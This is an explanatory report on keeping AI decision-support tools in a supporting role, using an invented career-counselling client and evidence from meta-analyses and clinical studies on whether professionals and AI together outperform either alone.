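# Keeping AI decision-support tools in a supporting role: design, consultation with professionals, and the limits of control after release

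## Decision support, augmentation and the career counselling case

A decision-support tool is software that gives a recommendation, a score or a shortlist to someone who then decides. Radiologists use such tools when they read scans, child-protection workers when they choose which reports to follow up, and career counsellors when they look for occupations that might suit a client. Many of these tools now use machine learning, and their developers often say the software is meant to help professionals, not replace them. Whether that proves true depends partly on the design and partly on people the developer may never meet.

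Augmentation means using a tool to improve a professional's work while the professional continues to do it. For example, a counsellor who knows two hundred occupations well may use a tool that searches three thousand to find one she would have missed, then discuss it with her client. Where researchers can measure accuracy, augmentation means that the professional is more accurate with the tool than without it. Synergy is a stricter standard, because the professional and the tool together must also be more accurate than the tool alone. Substitution means using the tool in place of the professional's judgement or the professional. An employment service that replaces its counselling desk with a website has substituted the tool for the counsellor. A counsellor who reads out the top of the list to every client has also substituted the tool for her own judgement, though less visibly.

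The developer builds the tool and states its purpose, and might be a university group that writes software for school counsellors. The deployer is the organisation that puts the tool into use, such as an employment service, school or careers office. The client is the person the decision concerns, in this field a job seeker or student. The end user is the person who operates the software, who can be the counsellor in one office and the client in another.

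Intended use is the purpose, users and setting that the developer states, for instance "for trained counsellors, in a first interview, with school leavers". The term in European and UK law is "intended purpose", and legal duties are attached to it. Release is the point at which people outside the developer's control can use the tool, as a hosted service or as a download. For example, a career recommender remains under its developer's control while students try it out in a supervised workshop, and is released when any school can sign up for it.

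### From a work history to a shortlist

A career recommender turns a job history into a ranked list of possible next jobs. Johary, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe a recent recommender from Ghent University in enough detail to follow how it works from start to finish.

The input is a CV, which is free text in whatever order and language its owner chose. A large language model extracts the jobs, their dates and the highest level of education. The Ghent group ran this step on about 400,000 CVs from the Flemish public employment service and released 355,315 career paths.

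Next, the software matches each job to a standard list, so that "sales associate", "shop assistant" and the Dutch "verkoopster" all count as the same work. The usual list in Europe is ESCO, the European Union's classification of occupations and skills, which has 3,007 occupations in the version the group used. Matching is difficult to automate. In *KARRIEREWEGE*, Senger, Campbell and colleagues (2024) linked the official German occupation titles to ESCO for a dataset of 568,888 career paths. Their best automatic method, a prompted language model, got about 60% of the links right, and ESCO's own search interface got 31%. In the end, two people did the matching by hand and used the automatic matches only to speed up the work. Job titles in people's own CVs are messier than these official ones. Newer models probably do better, but a wrong match at this step affects every later step.

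The software then converts the description of each occupation into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, so that related occupations lie close together. The Ghent model goes through the client's jobs in order. It carries forward more or less of the earlier history depending on the years between jobs, and adjusts the result according to the level of education. The output is a single vector, h, for the whole career so far.

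Ranking means comparing h with the vector oₖ of every occupation on the list. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which lies between −1 and 1, and a formula turns the cosines into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(cos(h, oₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(h, oⱼ)/τ)

The model depends heavily on the number τ, the "temperature". With 3,007 candidates and bare cosines, no occupation could get a probability above about 0.25%, so the model could not learn to give the right one a high probability. When Johary and colleagues removed the temperature, the share of cases with the right answer in the top ten fell from 41% to 25%. The software sorts the occupations by probability, and the top five or ten become the shortlist.

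On the Flemish data, the job the person took next was among the top ten suggestions 41% of the time and ranked first about 16% of the time. On the German data, it was in the top ten 70% of the time. A crude method that only counts which jobs most often follow the last one had top-ten rates of 34% on the Flemish data and 56% on the German, so a fair part of what the client sees is what people in her job tend to do next. Johary and colleagues think a shortlist suits counselling better than a single prediction.

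A deeper problem is that the "right answer" is the job each person took, whether or not it suited them. If someone took a bad job because the rent was due, a model that predicted that job is counted as correct. Past discrimination in hiring enters the training data in the same way. The model also suggests jobs too similar to the client's last one. On a scale from 0 (same occupation) to 4 (a different major group), its suggestions for the Flemish data averaged 1.66 from the client's last job, while people's real moves averaged 2.95. Johary and colleagues say that a counselling tool meant to help people explore would have to promote more distant options, and that theirs does not. They add that advice which helps one job seeker can stop helping, or do harm, when many competing job seekers get the same list.

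None of these steps involves a counsellor. Senger and colleagues name recruitment, career counselling and workforce planning as uses for the same kind of prediction, and the ranking would be the same in all three. Whether the tool supports a counsellor therefore depends on what the developer builds around the list and how people use it.

### An invented client

Marta is 38. Her CV shows eight years as a shop assistant, five as a warehouse order picker, and a secondary-school certificate. Her contract has run out, and she has an appointment with a counsellor at the public employment service. The counsellor enters her CV into the tool, which returns five occupations. The client and the list are made up, but the list has the bias towards nearby jobs that the Ghent group measured.

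| Rank | Suggested occupation | What the CV leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Warehouse worker | Her doctor has told her to stop heavy lifting |
| 2 | Forklift operator | Shifts start before the first bus, and she has no car |
| 3 | Shop assistant | She left shop work because nobody could look after her son at weekends |
| 4 | Stock clerk | Desk work with regular hours, but she says she is no good with computers |
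| 5 | Delivery driver | She has no driving licence |

A longer form could collect some of this information. A chatbot that asked about health, transport and childcare would rule out the driving job and probably the warehouse job, so the counsellor doesn't deserve credit for everything in the right-hand column.

The rest of the appointment is harder to capture on a form. Marta wants the warehouse job because she knows the work, it is at the top of the list, and she could start on Monday. The counsellor objects that, with her back, she would be out of work again by winter. Marta rejects the stock clerk job because it involves computers. But she has mentioned in passing that she does the invoices and wages for her brother's garage, and she has done them on a computer for six years. The work is unpaid, so it is not on her CV. The counsellor points this out, which leads to a sixth option, accounts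 assistant, that the tool could not have ranked highly.

Wei Huang, a career counsellor at the University of Toronto, works through a similar case in CareerWise's *Enhancing human expertise rather than replacing it*. A history graduate wants to work in museums, cannot afford more study, and sees little value in six years spent helping to run a family business that hosts international students. Huang's advisor talks to the student before opening any AI tool, to learn whether they are discouraged, fixed on one path or short of money. The advisor then uses AI to help name the student's skills and widen the options, checks the results against the student's circumstances, and separates the job needed now from the career wanted later. The University of Aberdeen's *Working with AI in Careers Guidance*, a toolkit for practitioners, divides the work in much the same way: software generates and structures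 information, and the professional handles meaning, emotional support and judgement. Both accounts come from careers professionals, who have an obvious interest in how the work is divided. They describe good practice and explain clearly what a counsellor can add, but do not measure how often counsellors add it.

### How developers state their intent

In *PSY-STEP*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) built 6,425 synthetic dialogues in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy, which treats distress by finding and reframing a person's automatic negative thoughts. They used the dialogues to train a counselling agent called STEPPER, which is unrelated to the Ghent recommender despite its name. In their ethics statement, they write that the system is "not intended to replace professional human counselors" and that they did not design it for unsupervised clinical use. They position it as "a decision-support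 and research tool" and add that real-world use would need clinical validation and regulation.

The label does not fit the system well. STEPPER talks to the client. At each turn it selects the next counselling move and generates the sentence that the client reads, and there is no step at which a professional receives a recommendation and decides. Lee and colleagues tested it in full sessions with simulated clients and compared it with other AI models acting as the counsellor. Their paper opens with the shortage of mental health professionals, which is a reason to want something that works where no professional is available. They call the system research, and the design makes sense as research. But they list the dataset as open, and the underlying model, Llama 3.1 8B, is free to download and small enough to run on one good graphics card. Somebody could build a counselling app from these parts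 without reading the ethics section.

The other way is to build the intent into the software. Peter Weber and Bernd-Joachim Ertelt have tried this with a tool for career counsellors at HdBA, the German federal employment agency's university. The project page, *E-KI-B*, lists the University of Trier and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence as partners. *AI in Career Guidance and Vocational Orientation in Schools* (2026), a conference paper from HdBA, describes the aim as "augmentation", meaning that the tool should widen what teachers and counsellors can do without replacing them.

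The most detailed account is an outside evaluation, *Evaluationsbericht zur "Einbindung von KI in die Berufsberatung und in die Ausbildung"* (Fischer, 2026). The tool has three functions, all optional. It records the client's criteria from the conversation by speech recognition, proposes questions or topics when the counsellor asks for them, and filters occupations. A search brings up five occupations from BERUFENET, the employment agency's public database, which counsellors already know and can check. The counsellor then picks a search strategy, such as working through criteria that rule out an occupation, and the tool shows a series of closed questions, for example about the client's school certificate. If the conversation already contains an answer, the tool highlights it, but the counsellor has to click it. In the map of recorded information about the client, the AI's suggestions appear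 in light blue and turn dark blue when the counsellor confirms them.

The Weber tool gives the counsellor something to decide at nearly every step, whereas STEPPER leaves the counsellor nothing to decide. But a counsellor who approves the inputs may still not control the result. In one of Fischer's own trials, the number of suitable occupations jumped from 16 to 293 after he asked the built-in assistant, Nova, which ones were still on the shortlist, and he could not see why.

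A statement of intent in a paper or user interface, such as "This tool does not replace counsellors", expresses a wish about other people's conduct. Unlike "this tool covers 3,007 occupations", it does not describe a property of the software. The developer can make replacement easier or harder, but whether it happens depends on the employment service, the client and the counsellor, who can replace herself by no longer thinking about the list.

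### From the developer to the client

Usually, a developer builds the tool and states its intended use, a deployer acquires it and sets the conditions of work, a professional uses it under those conditions, and the client lives with the outcome. The tool's role can change at three points: in the professional's habits, in the deployer's decisions, and when clients use the tool alone. The evaluation of the Weber tool gives only early hints of all three. All testing used simulated clients. The focus groups had 43 participants and the survey had 97 respondents, 59 of whom had only watched a demonstration. In the survey, 82% agreed that the counsellor remains the central figure in the conversation, but opinions about a prototype do not show what counsellors will do on a busy working day.

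A decision-support tool can change counsellors' habits even when they keep every formal power. One focus-group participant described a session with a talkative simulated client who had many interests. The group ended up playing "a detective game" to find the right occupation, narrowing the options when this participant would have opened them up. For this participant, counselling should make clients better able to decide and act for themselves, and a tool built to match people to occupations worked against that. Only four focus-group comments concerned this narrowing, but in that session it happened even though the counsellors were approving every entry, as the designers intended. Other participants wanted fewer approvals, because a real appointment may last twenty minutes and the clicking interrupts the conversation. Fewer approvals would give counsellors more time to look at the client but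 fewer chances to notice a mistake.

Deployers set appointment lengths and caseloads, decide whether the tool's output goes into the client's file, and can change all of this years after the developer has stopped working on the tool. HdBA mentions cooperation with the national employment agency, which would be a very large deployer, as a next step. One participant in the evaluation expected the number of counsellors to keep falling anyway, and thought the tool a good supplement for that reason. A manager with the same expectation could conclude that the service doesn't need to hire another counsellor.

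Finally, clients may not need the deployer to use the tool. Participants imagined clients using it in the waiting room and bringing the result to the appointment, and one thought this might make some appointments unnecessary and leave more time for the others. That may be a good use of everyone's time, but it differs from the use the developers describe. It is not unusual, however. According to *AI in Career Guidance and Vocational Orientation in Schools*, AI in career guidance has so far mostly been self-help for students, and few tools serve professionals directly. If Marta opens the recommender at home, she is the end user. She gets the same five occupations, and her work for the garage is left out unless the software includes a question about unpaid work.

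## When a professional and a tool together do better than either alone

If Marta can open the recommender at home, her employment service has to decide whether she still needs an appointment with a counsellor. To decide on evidence, it would have to compare the counsellor alone, the recommender alone, and the two together. If the two together did better than the counsellor alone (augmentation), the service would have a reason to buy the software. Accuracy would also be a reason to keep the counsellor only if the two together did better than either alone (synergy).

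The Ghent group tested its recommender without counsellors, and Fischer's evaluation collected opinions, so neither compared a professional and a tool together with each alone. Most of the evidence on this comparison comes from medicine and laboratory tasks, where people can do much better with a tool than without it and still do worse than the tool alone. In *RareLens* (2026), a study of a language-model system for rare diseases, unaided physicians handled 0.8% of cases successfully from start to finish. Physicians using the system handled 10.0%, and the system alone handled 21.3%.

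### The 2024 meta-analysis

The standard reference on this question is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. This puts different tasks, such as diagnosis and summary writing, on the same scale so their results can be pooled. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

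Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI usually did better than people alone, with an average effect size (g) of 0.64. On the outcomes they measured, however, the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The 0.64 may be somewhat inflated, because the pattern of results suggests that studies showing a gain over people alone were more likely to be published. The researchers found no sign of this bias for the −0.23.

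The average covers two opposite results. The combination beat both people and AI alone where people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54). Both results appeared in one set of experiments that used the same interface and participant pool. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. At classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Thomas Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't test it.

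The type of task also mattered. When people chose among options, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). The estimate was positive for creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes, the true effect could easily be zero. Ranking occupations for Marta is the first kind of task, and drafting a plan with her is closer to the second. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no detectable difference, and neither did using experts as participants.

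In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Only three experiments split the work in advance. In one, physical therapists corrected the system's analysis of a patient, and the system then produced the assessment. This reached 93% accuracy, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the system alone. In another, a model classified the images it expected to classify better than a person would and passed the rest to a person. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% and 75% for the two working alone. In the third, people who edited AI summaries produced worse ones than people who wrote their own. Three experiments are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the first two are among the clearer cases of synergy in the collection.

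### Results since 2023

Most of those experiments used AI from before the current generation of language models. Results also seemed to improve over the period. The average for person and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone, rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023. One might have expected generative AI to continue the trend.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, in which AI agents do the analysis and keep it updated. By the October 2026 release, the agents had extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As in the same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). The two collections of studies differ too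 much to conclude that results have worsened since 2024. The agents may also have misread papers. A second AI model rechecked 30 papers at each stage and found no wrong figures among the extracted results, but that is a small check.

The comparison with AI alone draws on 54 experiments, while the comparison with people alone draws on 451. So most researchers who study people working with generative AI still don't report how the AI performs by itself. A developer can cite hundreds of experiments that support augmentation, but most of them don't help decide whether the professional should stay.

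Medical trials have had similar results. In a 2024 trial described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), physicians who used GPT-4 had a median diagnostic score of 76%, against 74% for physicians without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians working with AI did not automatically do better than AI alone. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the trials that compared physicians alone, AI alone and the two together, and also found no general advantage for the combination.

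Writing tasks look more promising. In one intensive care unit, healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports that an estimated 85% of ratings were 4 or higher for AI drafts revised by physicians, compared with 65% for texts by physicians alone and 53% for texts by AI alone.

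Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) make a serious case that the experiments underrate people. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback about which answers had been right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback. When participants saw AI explanations without feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was 0.30, but the interval included zero. None of the experiments varied the feedback itself, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. If Berger and colleagues are right, though, it is hard for career counsellors to learn when to override a tool. Marta's counsellor may never hear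 whether she kept the job, whereas an endoscopist may get a laboratory result within days.

Talking with a chatbot may also help. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a chatbot. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by about 16. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, although a gain over people alone counts only as augmentation here. With both models, however, the pairs also did better than either the person or the model alone, and people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself.

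They then applied the same method to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with an explanation and could not reply. On every item the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The tasks and the AI systems differed between the two datasets, so dialogue may not be the only reason the results differed. Still, a list of five occupations is also fixed advice, and a counsellor can't ask why it leaves out office work.

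### Counting who was right

These averages don't show where a pair loses its accuracy. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set out a way to find out. The professional gives an answer, the tool gives its answer, and the professional then makes a final decision. Each of the three is right (1) or wrong (0), so three digits describe every case. For example, 101 means that the professional was right, the tool was wrong, and the professional rightly stuck to her answer. Campagner and colleagues call these reliance patterns, and they counted them in seven clinical studies. Two of the studies look like this:

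| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 111 | Both right, final decision right | 947 | 6,464 |
| 101 | Clinician rightly overrode the tool | 202 | 954 |
| 010 | Clinician wrongly overrode the tool | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Clinician rightly switched to the tool's answer | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Clinician wrongly switched to the tool's answer | 21 | 540 |
| 001 | Both wrong, final decision right | 1 | 245 |
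| 110 | Both right, final decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 000 | All wrong | 82 | 1,126 |

Human correction holds when the professional's right overrides of the tool outnumber her wrong ones (101 is more common than 010). Algorithmic correction holds when her right switches to the tool's answer outnumber her wrong ones (011 is more common than 100). The main theorem is that the pair achieves synergy if and only if both conditions hold, provided the professional never changes an answer that she and the tool agree on.

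A professional working with a tool gets different results from the tool alone only when she overrides it. The pair therefore does better than the tool exactly when her overrides correct more errors than they introduce. Similarly, the pair does better than the professional alone exactly when giving up her first answer corrects more errors than it introduces.

In practice people do sometimes change an answer that both parties had agreed on, which adds a term. Writing each pattern for the number of cases that show it:

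final − tool = (101 − 010) + (001 − 110)

final − professional = (011 − 100) + (001 − 110)

The professional and the tool do better together than either alone when both lines are positive. This follows from arithmetic, so the seven studies could not have refuted it, and Campagner and colleagues overstate slightly when they call the studies an empirical validation. The counts can still show where the loss occurs.

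In the knee study, radiologists classified lesions on MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI. Across 1,548 decisions, their final answers were 77% accurate, compared with 76% for their first answers and 80% for the tool alone. They overrode the tool rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, a net loss of 36 cases compared with the tool. They lost another 10 on balance by changing answers on which they and the tool had agreed. Compared with their own first answers, they gained 46 cases and lost 21 by switching to the tool's answer, so after the same loss of 10 they were 15 cases ahead. They could have done much better, since at least one of the two was right in 95% of cases.

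In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists judged video clips with a real AI tool. The endoscopists alone scored 77%, the tool alone 73%, and the two together 80%. The endoscopists were right 954 times and wrong 251 times when they overrode the tool, and right 827 times and wrong 540 times when they switched to its answer.

The endoscopists could, to a fair degree, tell whether to believe their own answer or the tool's, while the radiologists kept their first answer almost regardless of whether it was correct. When only the tool was right, the radiologists kept their own answer 84% of the time and the endoscopists 23%. The endoscopists were also less likely to keep a correct answer. When only the clinician was right, they kept theirs 64% of the time, compared with 91% for the radiologists.

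### The dominance trap

Clinicians and the tool together did better than either alone in three of the seven studies, and in all three the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the tool. In the other four, the tool was more accurate, and human correction failed every time. Campagner and colleagues call this the dominance trap. In their account, people rely too much on a strong tool and stop catching its mistakes, so the pair can no longer beat it.

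The pattern agrees with the 2024 meta-analysis, but the counts show that clinicians relied on the tool too little, which contradicts the explanation that they relied on it too much. Over-reliance would do most of its damage by leading clinicians to abandon right answers. In the knee study, they did that 21 times but wrongly overrode the tool 238 times. The corresponding figures in the other three failures were 12 and 102, 75 and 649, and 61 and 350. Pranav Rajpurkar described the same problem in a randomised study of 227 radiologists at the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI outperformed most of the radiologists, but its help brought no average improvement because they gave its output too little weight.

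Over-reliance may still be a real problem that these studies were poorly suited to detect. In all seven, the clinicians had to commit to an answer before they saw the tool's, which forces people to think about the case and may also make them reluctant to change their answer. Hiring offers better evidence on professionals who stop checking cases carefully, and it is closer to the work of an employment service than reading knee scans is. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment in which recruiters who had a higher-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters who had a deliberately imperfect one.

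Whichever way people fail, synergy gets harder to achieve as the tool improves. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the tool is wrong 200 times, and the professional would be right in 150 of those. If she catches all 150 errors, she can wrongly override the tool up to 149 times and still beat it. If a better tool is wrong only 20 times, and she would be right in 15 of those, she can make at most 14 wrong overrides in the 980 cases where the tool is right, even if she catches all 15 errors. Few people are that selective, and never overriding the tool would only match its accuracy. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* predicts for this reason that the gap between what tools could achieve and what people achieve with them will widen. Campagner and colleagues hope that it will help to train users on examples of AI errors and to design screens that slow them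 down.

A developer who wants to keep counsellors in the work therefore has an incentive problem, since each improvement to the model weakens the accuracy argument for the counsellor. That argument is safer when the counsellor has information the tool lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats this mathematically. When a person and a tool draw on much the same information, the person tends to mistake the tool's agreement for independent confirmation. If the overlap is large enough, assistance is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the tool should decide alone. A counsellor who has only read Marta's CV has roughly the same information as the tool. A counsellor who has heard about her back, the bus and the garage invoices knows more, and keeps that advantage even if the model gets better at reading CVs, though a chatbot that asks good questions might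 take it away.

### Is accuracy the right test?

All of this assumes that the pair's job is to be accurate. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that synergy, which they call complementarity, should not be the gold standard. They say it has little theory behind it and can be measured only after someone has established the right answers, so a professional can't use it to decide what to do with the case in front of her. It is also purely relative, so an unskilled person and a bad tool can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. A good average can also hide worse results for one group of clients. Finally, any gain counts as a success, however much time, money or effort it took.

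Their alternative starts from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. A patient diagnosed by a doctor using a tool wants to know whether that process is reliable. A record of synergy is evidence that it is, as are facts about whether the tool predicts the right thing, how the clinic trains its staff, and who monitors errors and updates. But a process can be reliable without synergy. No doctor can improve on a perfect tool, but a doctor who always defers to one is still part of a reliable process. Ferrario and colleagues therefore advise regulators against making synergy a legal requirement.

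On cost, they propose a formula:

net gain = Δ − λc

Here Δ is the reduction in error compared with the better of the two alone, c is the resources that working together requires, and λ is the smallest improvement the institution will accept per unit of those resources. The colorectal pair made 3.4 fewer errors per hundred cases than the endoscopists alone. If using the tool added a minute per case, a figure invented for illustration, avoiding each error would take about half an hour of an endoscopist's time. Most hospitals would presumably accept that. In one of the other endoscopy studies, the pair made 1.6 fewer errors per hundred cases, so avoiding each error would take about an hour.

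But the formula applies only when Δ is positive, and in both meta-analyses the average pair does worse than the better of the two alone. In the knee study, a hospital using the pair would accept three more errors per hundred than the tool makes alone, and would also pay for the radiologists' time. That could still be the right choice. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person may be worth including if she prevents rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. If the 202 right overrides had spared patients an unnecessary operation and the 238 wrong ones had been trivial, the pair would be preferable. Someone with the patients' records could check this, but it can't be determined from the counts because all errors count equally in them.

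The weakness of the broader proposal is that Ferrario and colleagues give no rule for weighing the different kinds of evidence. An organisation could point to its training courses and audits and call the process reliable without finding out that the tool does better alone. They are right that accuracy shouldn't be the only test, but a service that never measures it can't know how much accuracy it is giving up for the other things it values.

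Their objection is strongest in career counselling, because the available measure of accuracy, the job a person took, is so poor. If most people with Marta's CV take warehouse jobs and her counsellor steers her towards accounts work instead, that measure would tend to count the best part of the appointment as a wrong override. The remedy is to measure a better outcome, such as whether clients are still in work a year later and would choose the same job again. Even then, nobody would know how Marta would have fared in the job she didn't take, so the service couldn't fill in the eight rows of the table case by case. It would have to assign clients at random to a counsellor, the recommender, or both, and compare the groups.

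## Designing the screen and the workflow so that the professional decides

Before Marta's employment service could run such a trial, someone would have to decide what the counsellor sees. Using the same ranking, the tool could show her one recommended job, show her five jobs to discuss, or show her nothing until she has written down her own ideas. These choices affect how much of the decision she really makes.

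The radiologists in the knee study erred mostly by overruling the tool when it was right. Designers usually worry about the opposite mistake, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a tool's output when it is wrong. A screen that makes users more sceptical helps with automation bias but leads them to overrule correct output more often, so a developer has to find out which mistake the tool's users make.

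### Underweighting and double-counting

The most detailed evidence comes from the study of 227 radiologists that Rajpurkar described, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used chest X-rays from 324 past patients and varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference answers.

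The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's and slowed their work by about 4%, but did not make them more accurate on average. But seeing the clinical history cut their average error by 4%.

The average hid gains and losses. Predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who did only that would still move in the right direction and merely stop short. Agarwal and colleagues therefore modelled how the radiologists revised their estimates:

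log-odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without the AI)

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. Someone who weighs everything correctly gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and her own (d), and counts as "evidence from the AI" only what the AI adds to what she already knows. For the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so they gave the AI far less weight than their own reading. The model also fitted best on the assumption that they treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

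Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts one patient's chance of having it at 30%. The AI also gives 30%, based on the same shadow. She has learned nothing new and should stay at 30%. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she goes up to 42%. If she treats it as independent but gives it less weight, she ends up between 30% and 42%, which is still too high.

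Marta's counsellor could make the same mistake when a tool that has read the same CV agrees with her. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggests training AI to concentrate on information that the person is not already using. A career tool might show how long people with Marta's history stayed in each job they moved to, which few counsellors could know. Moehring argues in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that such a tool may be less accurate by itself and still improve the joint result. Most of the work falls to the developer, and a deployer can't easily undo the choice because it is built into the model during training rather than set in a menu.

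### Handing the hard cases to the professional

If people are bad at combining their own judgement with a prediction, a developer can have the tool decide the cases where its confidence score is high and leave the rest to the professional.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared this arrangement with several others. About 2,000 people in the United States each judged whether 40 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They earned money for right answers and could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. The researchers calibrated its output so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true.

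| Design | Correct answers | Human time per statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see the AI's probability on every statement | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people see its probability on the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

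The AI alone got 73.3% of the statements right. People who saw its probability on every statement did better than people without help, but worse than the AI alone. Dividing the statements between people and the AI was more accurate than any of these approaches.

Dividing the work helps because it gives each group of statements to whoever judges them better, people or the AI. When the AI gave a statement an 81% chance of being true, anyone who agreed with it would have been right 81% of the time, while participants were right 78% of the time. When the AI gave a 50% chance, anyone who agreed would have been right half the time, but participants were right 62% of the time. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements assigned to them made no detectable difference, since a probability near 50% gives little information.

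The X-ray data support the same conclusion. For cloudy areas in the lung, a common finding, Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each case, depending on what a missed diagnosis costs. If it costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly all cases. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the best plan would have shown them the prediction far more often. Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol have urged radiologists to consider a "division of labor" with AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

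A better model leaves fewer decisions to people. In a 2026 revision of the fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search. The model alone would get 86.4% of statements right. Showing people its probability for every statement would lower accuracy to 83.0%, while dividing the statements between the model and people would raise it slightly above the model's own, to 86.7%, with people deciding 14% of them. These figures assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

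This design has a drawback for a developer who wants the professional to decide, because the tool replaces the professional in every case it does not pass on. It also needs a tool whose confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. A recommender's confidence about Marta can be high because her CV is typical, and it would be just as high if she could no longer lift a box. The Ghent recommender's first suggestion was usually not the job the person took next, so a cautious threshold would send almost every client to a counsellor. The deployer usually has the most to gain from lowering the threshold, since that saves appointments at once, and the counsellors never see the clients who are not passed on.

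### A shortlist or the evidence instead of one answer

A shortlist lets the professional choose between options, and a screen can go further by showing facts about the case without recommending anything. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied both approaches in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* with intensive-care doctors treating sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. They divided the content of AI screens into eight kinds of "reasoning cue", single pieces of information such as an unusual feature of the patient, a risk score, how often other clinicians chose a treatment, or a recommended plan. After observing six care teams, they asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud through four difficult cases, three of them with an AI screen.

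Physicians were more likely to consider a treatment when the AI screen named it. In one case, every AI screen mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw the mention, 12 considered starting them and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered starting them. A shortlist can thus lead a professional to consider more options, but it can also keep her attention on the ones it lists. A counsellor who works through Marta's five occupations may never consider accounts assistant.

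Physicians thought more independently when they saw a patient's unusual features. One screen flagged a patient's history of heart valve disease, a reason to be careful with fluids. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for other signs, concluded that the problem had resolved, and decided she could tolerate more fluid. Features that made a patient typical had no visible influence. For Marta, the tool might usefully flag that she left shop work after eight years. The counsellor would probably ask why, and would hear about the weekends and her son.

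Only five or six physicians saw each screen with each case, and the study recorded how they reasoned but did not test whether their decisions were better. Some disliked the extra reading, and one asked why the screen showed options that no reasonable doctor would choose. A deployer can usually avoid the extra reading by showing only the top of the list, but this also removes the benefit of showing the other options.

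### Showing uncertainty

A probability or a colour beside each suggestion should help the professional decide when to rely on the tool and when to look harder. It does not need to be precise. In the fact-checking experiment, three levels worked as well as exact probabilities, and they take only a moment to read.

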